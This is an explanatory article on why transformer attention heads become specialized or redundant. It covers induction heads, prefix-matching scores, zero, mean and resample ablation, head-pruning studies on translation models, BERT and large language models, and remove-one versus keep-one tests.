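# When and why transformer attention heads become specialized or redundant

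## What an attention head does, and what specialized and redundant mean

An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel inside each attention layer of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind nearly all current language models. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, each head determines which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. The heads in a layer start training with random weights and no assigned roles, but some develop a recognizable function. These are usually called "specialized", while heads that researchers can delete with little effect on the output are usually called "redundant". Each term has several meanings. The distinction matters to anyone looking for the part of a model that produces a behavior, such as copying a name or refusing a harmful request, because a deletion experiment will miss a head's role if other heads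 take over its work.

### The formula

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research). Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it back to them. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The layers between the attention layers, known as MLPs, process each token's vector separately, so only attention heads move information from one token to another.

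Stack the vectors of *n* tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. Head $h$ first computes where to look:

$$A^h=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q^h)(XW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The weights $W_Q^h$ turn each token's vector into a query, and the weights $W_K^h$ turn it into a key, both of length $d_k$ (64 in GPT-2 small). The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key scores how strongly *i* attends to *j*. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Token *i*'s scores form row *i* of a table, and the softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by the row's total, so each row sums to one. Language models also mask out later tokens, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The resulting table $A^h$ is the attention pattern.

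What the head writes depends on two other matrices. $W_V^h$ turns each token's vector into a value, the attention pattern takes a weighted average of the values, and $W_O^h$ maps that average back to full width. Textbook accounts, such as the one that Kadem and Zheng (2026) give in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, put the heads' averages side by side and multiply the whole by one output matrix $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that cutting $W_O$ into one block per head gives a plain sum:

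$$\mathrm{Concat}(A^1XW_V^1,\dots,A^HXW_V^H)\,W_O=\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^h X W_V^h W_O^h$$

The layer adds this sum to $X$, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization. The query and key weights determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights determine what it adds, so one can study the two halves separately. A researcher can also subtract one head's output without changing the outputs of the other heads in the layer. But later layers respond nonlinearly to the total, so heads whose outputs add up in the residual stream need not have effects that add up in the final answer. This causes much of the difficulty with the word "redundant".

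Most current open models use a variant called grouped-query attention, defined in *GQA* (2023). Each head keeps its own query weights, but all the heads in a group share one set of key weights and one set of value weights. The method is widely used because this sharing reduces the memory needed to store past keys and values. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it "all but ubiquitous".

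### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The simplest recognizable head is the previous-token head, which puts most of its attention on the token just before the current one. It is not much use on its own, but combined with a second head in a later layer it forms the induction circuit, the best-understood mechanism in the field.

In a sequence A B ... A, where the letters stand for any tokens (for example, "Mrs Dursley", some text, then "Mrs" again), B is a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs make this prediction. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to A and writes A's identity into B's residual stream. In the second layer, an induction head computes its keys from that added information, so the key at B encodes that the previous token was A. The query at the second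 A encodes that the current token is A. The query and key match, which produces a high score, so the head attends to B. Its value and output weights then copy the identity of the token at that position, which raises the logit of B.

An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this. Its attention score between two tokens depends only on those two tokens, and B by itself contains no information about what preceded it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

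The mechanism has held up fairly well under direct tests. Elhage and colleagues ran their induction heads on random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still found the repeats. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing a previous-token head's pattern with perfect attention to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head would cause. Replacing induction heads' patterns with an idealized induction pattern recovered only about 65%, and another 10% once the ideal pattern also matched on two preceding tokens. Induction therefore describes most of what those heads did, but leaves about a quarter unexplained. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different version of the circuit, in which the earlier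 head copies the *position* of the previous A and the induction head attends one place further on.

### The prefix-matching score

Researchers who want to find induction heads in a large model need a number, and the usual one is the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give it in a clean form. Write down a random sequence of length $L$, repeat it once, and average the attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token *after* its own earlier occurrence:

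$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L}A_{i,\;i-(L-1)}$$

With $L=4$, let the sequence be "lamp seven moss if lamp seven moss if". The weights here are invented.

| Position *i* | Token | Position that counts, *i* − 3 | Token there | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 2 | seven | 0.90 |
| 6 | seven | 3 | moss | 0.80 |
| 7 | moss | 4 | if | 0.70 |
| 8 | if | 5 | lamp | 0.60 |

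The score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.75, which indicates a strong induction pattern. A previous-token head with 0.95 of its attention on the preceding token could score at most 0.05. A head that spread its attention evenly over every token it could read would score 0.16, which is high for a head with no particular pattern, because the sequence is short. With the 50-token sequences that Aoyama and colleagues use, an even spread scores about 0.014.

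The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require copying, meaning that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so they attended to the right token but lowered its probability.

### Ablation

To learn what depends on a head, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with something else and observe what changes. The choice of replacement has a surprisingly large effect on the results.

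*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranks the correct name (here, Mary) above the other name 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues first tried zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, but the results were noisy. They suspected that later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset. If so, zero is an arbitrary replacement value that disrupts the model more than it should.

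They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set matters. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue that solves the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

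Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is based on this technique. It treats an explanation of a model as a claim about which internal values can be swapped between inputs without changing the model's behavior, and tests that claim by making the swaps.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Take a component's activation on an input and on a partner input with the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta$ the partner's value minus the original's. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose

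$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where +1 leaves the model as it was, 0 removes the signal that separates the two answers, and −1 inserts the opposite signal at full strength. Suppose a component has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2. Mean ablation with an average of 2.5 gives a dose of +0.5 and takes away only half the signal. Zero ablation gives −2, twice the full-strength opposite, so an experimenter who meant to delete a signal has reversed it.

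Still, the ablation methods sometimes agree in practice. *Successor Heads* (2023), which studies heads that map a token to the next one in a sequence, such as Monday to Tuesday, reports similar results from mean and resample ablation. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies reasoning models, found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, which seems appropriately cautious.

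Ablations also differ in which later computations they allow to change. A full ablation lets all of them change. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a pattern-preserving ablation, which keeps all attention patterns as they were originally and so measures only what the head contributes to later heads' *values*. Applied to a previous-token head, this would leave the induction head's pattern intact and miss the previous-token head's part in the circuit described above.

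### What "specialized" can mean

Sometimes "specialized" means that a head has a recognizable attention pattern. For example, we can identify a previous-token head by averaging its attention to the preceding token over ordinary text. But a head can do more than its label suggests. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 40-layer model that behaved like an induction head on random tokens, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85. When given the same sentence in English, French and German, it also attended to the word in the earlier language that was due to be translated next.

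Other authors call a head specialized if it has a causal effect on a task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five specific heads of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by about 41% under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by about 1% with either method. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, with a spread nearly as large as the drop. This is good evidence that the model's math performance depends on the five identified heads, but it doesn't show what they compute. A head could count as specialized by this test even if nobody can interpret its attention pattern.

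A head can also specialize in one kind of data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a two-layer model with two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer, then head, counting from zero). Their measure is, roughly, how much the model's error on a chosen body of text rises under small disturbances to one head's weights. The two heads scored almost the same on the full training mix, but 1:6 scored clearly higher on computer code. The passages where ablating 1:6 hurt the model most also had more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7. The paper calls 1:6 "partly specialized to code". Both heads still do induction, so they would look like copies of each other if judged by attention pattern alone.

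### What "redundant" can mean

A redundant head is one whose removal changes little, and there are at least three ways for that to happen.

The head may be idle on some inputs. When an induction head finds no earlier occurrence of the current token, it attends to the first token and, as Elhage and colleagues put it, does nothing. A token that collects attention in this way while contributing little content is called an attention sink. The same head may be indispensable two paragraphs later, when a surname is repeated, so testing it only on text with few repeats would make it look unnecessary.

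A head may also have a duplicate. In the Mary-and-John task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. In a copying test, the input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for all three, compared with less than 20% for an average head. All three are active in the intact model. Ablation can miss such heads. Suppose two of them each contribute 1.5 logits to a total margin of 3.5. Removing either one leaves a margin of 2 and the same answer, so a test that counts only right answers will show no effect. Olsson and colleagues add that layer normalization can hide the loss further, because it rescales whatever remains. The name movers are also clearly specialized, in both their attention pattern and their effect, so a head can be specialized and redundant at the same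 time.

The third possibility is a backup. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found other heads that normally contribute little to the answer but copy the name when the regular name movers are ablated. *ObserverBench* (2026) lists eight of them and reproduces the effect by ablating whole groups of heads. Such partial recovery within a single run of the model is called self-repair. Researchers now dispute whether any component really switches on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated signal, and that removing the signal only leaves their effect unopposed.

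Ablating one head at a time can have almost no effect in all three cases. Ablating heads together helps distinguish them. Removing a set of idle heads still changes little, but removing all the duplicates, or the main heads along with their backups, should do much more damage than you would expect from the single removals.

Researchers interpret these facts in three ways. The first is that a few specialized heads contribute most of what attention heads add to the model's performance, so many of the others can be pruned (permanently removed) with little loss. The second is that heads that look spare are often active duplicates of other heads or backups for them, so the small effect of removing one is weak evidence about what it does. The third is that the single head is the wrong unit of analysis, because one function can be spread across several heads and one head can perform parts of several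 functions.

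## The view that a few specialized heads do most of the work

The view is that a small number of heads account for most of what attention adds to a model's output, and that these are the heads with an identifiable role. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least for one model on one task. The second is harder to establish, and researchers still disagree about it.

### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

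Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) argued for both claims in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using models that translate English into Russian, German or French. In these models, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Encoder heads can attend to both earlier and later words. Some decoder heads attend to the words written so far, and others attend to the encoder's output. The study concentrated on the encoder, which had 48 heads in six layers.

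Voita and colleagues ranked the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score of the predicted word backwards among the components that produced it. In each layer, a few heads ranked far above the others. They then examined attention patterns, mainly those of the high-ranking heads, and found three types of head.

A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token.

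A syntactic head links words that stand in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. To identify these heads, Voita and colleagues ran a parser on held-out sentences and counted how often each head's largest weight fell on the right word. Many relations usually hold at a fixed distance, so a head counted as syntactic only if it was at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the most common distance. In an English–Russian model trained on subtitles, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time, compared with 46% for guessing. The best head for linking adjectives to nouns reached 81%, but guessing already gave 80%, so that head may have been positional.

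The third type was a single head in the first layer that points to the rarest words in the sentence. Voita and colleagues found such a head in each of the four models they examined. In the subtitle model, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common.

The researchers found the roles by looking mainly at heads they already considered important, which weakens this part of the study because it builds in some of the association between importance and having a role. They would have been less likely to name a role for an unimportant head whose pattern was equally regular but unfamiliar. The pruning experiment is a better test because the pruning method does not use the roles.

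### Pruning with random gates

The method works as follows.

1. Take a fully trained model and multiply the output of each encoder head $h$ by a gate $g_h$. The gate belongs to the head and does not depend on the sentence.
2. Ideally, training would now penalize the number of open gates. But a count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient.
3. Make each gate random instead. At every training step, draw its value from a distribution between 0 and 1 that has some probability of giving exactly 0 and some of giving exactly 1. (To build one, take a smooth distribution on that interval, stretch it slightly past both ends, and move whatever falls outside back to the nearest end.) A learned parameter $\phi_h$ sets the shape of each head's distribution.
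4. Penalize the probability that each gate is open, which does change smoothly, and continue training.

The full objective is

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{h}\bigl(1-P(g_h=0\mid\phi_h)\bigr)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates. Three heads with probabilities 0.99, 0.50 and 0.02 of being open would add 1.51 to it. The constant $\lambda$ is in effect a penalty per head, so training tends to close a gate when the head lowers the translation loss by less than $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. Nearly every gate ended up either almost always open or almost always closed, so Voita and colleagues could delete the closed heads and run the rest as an ordinary transformer.

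BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its word sequences match a human reference. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, the English–Russian model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, it kept 4 heads and lost 0.25 BLEU.

Pruning removed the heads with identifiable roles last. When 17 encoder heads remained, every role was still present. With fewer heads, the roles began to merge, and some positional heads also started to track grammatical relations.

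This merging was possible because the encoder kept training while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of the deleted encoder heads, but the surviving encoder heads still could. The result therefore shows that a translation encoder can work with a few specialized heads after further training, not that the other 38 heads had no effect in the original model.

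### Removal without retraining

In the same year, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models and changed nothing else. They used a large English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer and BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text rather than generating it. They had trained BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Later authors often overstate the paper's results, so the experiments are best considered separately.

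In their first experiment, Michel and colleagues set one head's output to zero at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU, from a starting score of 36.05. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". A head could be redundant in this sense because another head duplicates it or can take over when it is removed.

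In the second experiment, they deleted all but the best head in one layer and left the other layers intact. This caused no significant loss in performance for any BERT layer. In the translation model, when they chose the best head on separate data, the change was not significant for half of the layers. But keeping only one head in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered the score by almost 19 BLEU, which ruins the translation.

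Only the third experiment removed heads throughout the model. For this they needed a cheap measure of importance. They gave each head a multiplier $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the intact model, and measured how steeply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes when the multiplier moves:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value keeps $I_h$ from averaging out to zero for a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Removing heads from the lowest $I_h$ upward did not noticeably reduce performance until about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's were gone. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. On three other language tasks, the limit for BERT was 50% to 60%.

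Michel and colleagues found that one head was enough in many layers when they tested each layer separately, but wrote that neither model could be cut to one head in every layer without retraining or a substantial loss. People often cite the paper as showing that a transformer needs only one head per layer, which it does not show. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026), for example, summarizes it as often finding one head per layer sufficient.

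They also pruned a smaller German–English model at different stages of its training. After one or two passes through the data, performance fell steadily as they removed more heads, as you would expect if the heads all mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

### Larger language models

The translation models and BERT are small by current standards. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues repeated the experiment on OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. For each task, they ranked the heads by the same kind of gradient score and removed them 10% at a time without retraining. Average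 accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

The 70% figure is the most striking evidence that heads contribute unequally, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task, so heads removed for one task may be needed for another. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still choose it. On two of the tasks, zero-shot accuracy rose after they removed 70% of the heads, which may mean that the full model was not using its heads well on those tasks. They suggest that large models of this generation may be undertrained. If so, a model trained on more data might have fewer heads it could do without.

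Their results also give some support to the second claim. Heads with high prefix-matching scores, the mark of an induction head, were concentrated among the important ones. Removing the least important 20% of heads preserved most of the model's total prefix-matching score, which fell steeply only after 40% were removed. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads had some ability to copy.

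More recent results on pruning without retraining look less favorable. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Their method uses only the weights. It keeps heads with unusually large weights, assuming these are the specialists, and removes the rest. They compared it with methods that use gradients or activations.

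| Model | Best method | 12.5% of heads removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Weight size | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |

Dewage and colleagues don't give perplexities for the intact models, so the table doesn't show how much removing the first 12.5% of heads affected perplexity. But perplexity clearly rose steeply after that, and removing half the heads made both models substantially worse with every method they tried.

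This result probably differs from the 70% for OPT-66B partly because perplexity counts every token, while accuracy counts only the final choice. The models are also about a tenth of the size. A study of an older, smaller model suggests that the way heads are chosen matters a great deal too. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. They froze the model's weights and trained only an on-off gate for each head, with a penalty for open gates.

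A ranking scores each head while the others are present. Training gates together can find a combination of heads that works well, even one that no ranking would have picked. The percentage of heads that researchers can remove therefore depends on their search method as well as on the model, and a failed attempt to remove heads does not prove that they were needed.

### What grouped-query attention leaves to prune

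Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use grouped-query attention, with 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of key and value weights, so four heads share each set. Deleting one head removes its query and output weights, but the shared key and value weights must stay until all four heads are deleted. Dewage and colleagues calculate that deleting half the heads removes only about 8% of the parameters in such models, compared with up to 16% in models without sharing.

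Some methods therefore remove whole groups. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) deletes a key–value head together with all the query heads that depend on it, and uses the change in perplexity to choose which group to delete. This saves more memory but makes pruning a coarser test of specialization. If one query head in a group of four is important and the other three contribute little, the method must either keep all four or remove the important one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) prunes models with shared key–value heads by looking for heads that attend mostly to the first token.

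### Does a head's role predict whether pruning it does harm?

The main objection to the specialist view comes from Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), who pruned heads at random in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*. If a few specialized heads account for most of a model's performance, random pruning should be severely damaging, because it is as likely to remove those heads as any others.

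Removing 60% of the 144 heads in an English–Russian translation model and retraining the rest lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. Removing half the heads in BERT reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average over four tasks.

Voita and colleagues found that the important heads lie mostly in certain layers, such as the lower layers of the encoder. Budhraja and colleagues then removed half of all heads in two ways, once sparing those layers and once concentrating the cuts there to try to do more damage. The model scored 29.01 BLEU with the important layers spared and 29.35 with the cuts concentrated in them. At other pruning levels, the differences were small and went in both directions.

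This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use head roles to compress a model, but it is a weaker argument against the specialist view, for two reasons.

First, the deliberate test targeted layers and types of attention, but Budhraja and colleagues still picked heads at random within each layer. They never compared deleting the rare-word head, for example, with deleting another head in the same layer.

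The second reason is that the researchers retrained the models after every cut, the translation model for another 30 passes through the data and BERT for another 10. That is plenty of time for the remaining heads to learn what the removed heads had done. The weight changes were spread about evenly over the surviving heads. The extra training may even have hidden some of the damage. When the researchers removed a quarter of the English–Russian model's heads at random and retrained, the model scored 0.50 BLEU above the original.

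We can check whether the choice of heads matters even with retraining, because Budhraja and colleagues kept the same total numbers of heads as Voita's experiments on all three types of attention. Both groups trained English–Russian models on 2.5 million sentence pairs. The table gives the change in BLEU from each group's own full model. The ranges in the last column cover three ways of dividing the heads between encoder and decoder.

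| Heads kept, of 144 | Voita and colleagues: gates choose the heads | Voita and colleagues: same layout, trained from scratch | Budhraja and colleagues: random heads, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 to +0.04 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 to −0.31 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 to −1.05 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −2.14 to −1.26 |

The comparison is rough because the two groups' training setups differ, but the pattern makes sense. When about half the heads remain, it hardly matters which ones are kept. When 36 or fewer remain, keeping random heads reduces performance at least about twice as much as keeping the chosen ones, and the resulting model does about as badly as a small model trained from scratch, or worse. So the trained heads that the gates selected contained something that retraining did not fully replace.

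Without retraining, the choice of heads matters far more. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also removed 729 randomly chosen heads from GPT-2-XL, in five separate draws. Average perplexity rose from 10 to 147, whereas removing the 729 heads that the gates had selected lowered it slightly. The contrast was milder in two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, but random removal still more than doubled perplexity. Location seems to matter as well. In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) prune heads only in a model's higher layers and rescale what remains to compensate for the missing output. They report better results than earlier methods that need no retraining, across 27 datasets and four models including Llama-3.1-8B.

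*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) explains much of the disagreement in similar terms. Studies that hold the other heads fixed, as Michel and colleagues did, tend to find little connection between a head's importance and its interpretability. Voita and colleagues instead let the other heads adjust under a penalty on their number, and studies of this kind tend to end up with interpretable heads. But the more the remaining heads change, the less they correspond to the heads of the original model, so their roles may have changed too.

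Retraining before measuring makes sense for compression, but it can't show what an existing model depends on, because it produces a different model. The random-removal results support the claim that an existing model depends on some heads far more than others. They don't show whether the essential heads are the ones with recognizable patterns, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not sort the surviving heads by role.

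### Single heads with large effects

In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed one head at a time from four layers of several Qwen and Llama models and tested each version on 500 competition math problems. In three of the four models, removing head 3 of the first layer reduced scores to nearly zero. However, removing one head from a small math model raised its score on counting and probability problems by 16%.

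Some of the gain may be luck. The 500 problems cover seven subjects, or about 70 each on average, and this was the best result among dozens of pruned versions. With that many versions, some heads will appear harmful by chance. But Nguyen and colleagues also trained a system to predict from a question's text which head to remove, and tested it on problems it had not seen. Given the same small number of attempts, it solved more problems than ordinary sampling from the intact model. This suggests that some of the benefit is real, though it varies from question to question.

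The collapse is harder to dismiss as chance, but it may not show that the head is specialized in the usual sense. Nguyen and colleagues used zero ablation, so the head may only have been supplying a constant offset that later layers rely on. Mean ablation would help test this, but they left the cause of the collapse for later work.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) adds a separate category for heads that hurt performance, which don't fit neatly into a division between specialized and redundant. It fits a gate for each head under two conditions, one that favors open gates and one that favors closed gates. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open in both, "interfering" if its gate stays closed in both, and irrelevant to the task if its gate is open when open gates are favored and closed when closed gates are. The four heads whose removal improved translation in Michel and colleagues' experiments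 would presumably count as interfering.

### One task or many

All of these labels depend on the task. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's math performance depends on five heads that a researcher would have called redundant after testing the model only on general tasks.

A head's importance carries over between similar tasks. Michel and colleagues measured how removing a head affected a model's performance on its usual test set and on texts from a different source, and found a correlation above 0.5 between the two effects. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports that the importance of heads in BERT is highly correlated between datasets that pose the same kind of problem.

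A ranking of heads by importance carries over less well between different tasks. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues found positive correlations between the rankings for every pair of tasks, but some were as low as 0.13. They then pruned the model for one task using another task's ranking. On the three tasks they tested, removing half the heads barely affected accuracy. With 70% removed, the ranking from a reading-comprehension task caused sharp drops on two commonsense tasks, but this disadvantage disappeared when the prompt included five examples. They also averaged the rankings from all 14 tasks and tested the result on two new ones. The averaged ranking worked nearly as well as a task-specific one on a set of math questions, but less well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

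These results suggest that large models have a core of heads that matter for many tasks and others that matter for only some. The 70% figure applies to one task at a time. The share of heads that a model could lose without harming *any* of its abilities is probably much smaller, but none of these studies measures it.

The GPT-2-XL experiment best illustrates what a single benchmark can miss. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on Wikipedia text and reported perplexity on other text from the same collection, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the model to that kind of writing. When they trained the gates on LAMBADA instead, they removed a different set of heads, 558 in all.

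They also tested whether the pruned model could still recite its training data. They collected 5,540 passages for which the intact model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. After they removed the 729 heads, the model could do this for only 473 passages, a drop of 91.5%. Verbatim recall is fragile, since one wrong token counts as a failure, and removing heads at random reduced it even further by damaging the model in general. But the model without the 729 heads still predicted ordinary text well. At least some of those heads had been helping it reproduce memorized passages, and were redundant only in the sense that Wikipedia perplexity did not depend on them.

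## The view that redundant heads are working copies and backups

On this view, a head that researchers can delete without harm may have a working duplicate, or other parts of the model may take over its function after the deletion. The best evidence for duplicates comes from a very small model. Evidence that other parts take over comes from larger models too, but it is harder to interpret.

### Eight heads that learn the same job

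In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorize them and had to use induction. The trained model reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels in the sequence.

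All eight second-layer heads learned to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one, head 3 most strongly. Singh and colleagues then compared two kinds of ablation.

A remove-one test ablates a single head and leaves the rest intact. Removing head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other second-layer head barely lowered it. By this test alone, seven of the eight heads look useless and head 3 looks nearly useless.

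A keep-one test ablates every head in the layer except one. Head 3 alone reached 98%, head 2 alone 75% and head 5 alone 65%. The seven heads other than head 3 together also reached about 98%, so either head 3 or the other seven can do nearly the whole task. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition, even when they left head 3 out, so they call the heads additive.

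The evidence is less clear on whether the weaker heads are plain copies of head 3 or correct its mistakes. Head 3 alone fails on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If head 5 had specialized in those sequences, it should do better on them than usual, but its accuracy was 56%, below its usual 65%. Those sequences are probably just harder. On the other hand, when the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that only its copying could go wrong, head 3 made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. Head 3 made only 58 errors in this condition, so I don't put much weight on this difference.

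The model could learn the task with only one second-layer head. Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same initial weights once for each of the eight heads, leaving only that head active in the second layer. Every version reached near-perfect training performance, but learned later than the full model. With head 3 and any one other head active, the model learned almost as fast as with all eight. (The section on training covers their experiments on what sets this timing, in which they held parts of the circuit fixed.) Extra heads can therefore speed up learning even if they look superfluous afterwards.

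### How the copies connect to earlier heads

This model has three previous-token heads, heads 1, 2 and 5 of the first layer. Their connections to the induction heads overlap, so the induction heads do not each rely on a separate one. To trace these connections, Singh and colleagues left one head active in each layer and kept the second-layer values as they were in the intact model, so that the first-layer head could affect only where the second-layer head attended.

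| First-layer previous-token head | Second-layer heads that work with it alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 |

The best pair, first-layer head 2 with second-layer head 3, reached 90% accuracy. Testing heads by removing one at a time is as misleading in the first layer as in the second, because of the overlap. Only removing head 2 seemed to have a strong effect, because heads 1 and 5 had substitutes.

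Removing all three previous-token heads cut accuracy to 70% when the second-layer values stayed fixed, but left it at 99.85% when the second-layer attention patterns stayed fixed. The three heads therefore matter almost entirely for where the induction heads attend. Removing the other five first-layer heads cut accuracy to 34% with patterns fixed and barely changed it with values fixed, so these heads contribute to what the induction heads copy. A search for previous-token patterns would have missed their part in the circuit.

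### What remove-one and keep-one tests can show

An invented example illustrates how the tests differ. A model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. Without heads A, B and C, the wrong answer leads by 1 logit. Head A adds 3 logits to the right answer's margin, head B adds 2 and head C adds nothing, and these effects are additive.

| Test | Heads active | Margin | Answer | Probability of right answer |
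|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | A, B, C | 4 | right | 98% |
| Remove A | B, C | 1 | right | 73% |
| Remove B | A, C | 2 | right | 88% |
| Remove C | A, B | 4 | right | 98% |
| Keep A | A | 2 | right | 88% |
| Keep B | B | 1 | right | 73% |
| Keep C | C | −1 | wrong | 27% |

If the experimenter counts only right answers, the remove-one test gives the same result for all three heads, although only C is idle. The keep-one test separates C from the others. Recording probabilities would also have helped, since removing A or B noticeably lowers the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

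Keep-one tests can also mislead. Suppose A and B add only 0.8 logits each, so that the intact model has a margin of 0.6 and answers correctly. With A or B alone, the margin is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. A keep-one test would make both heads look useless, while a remove-one test would show that the model needs both.

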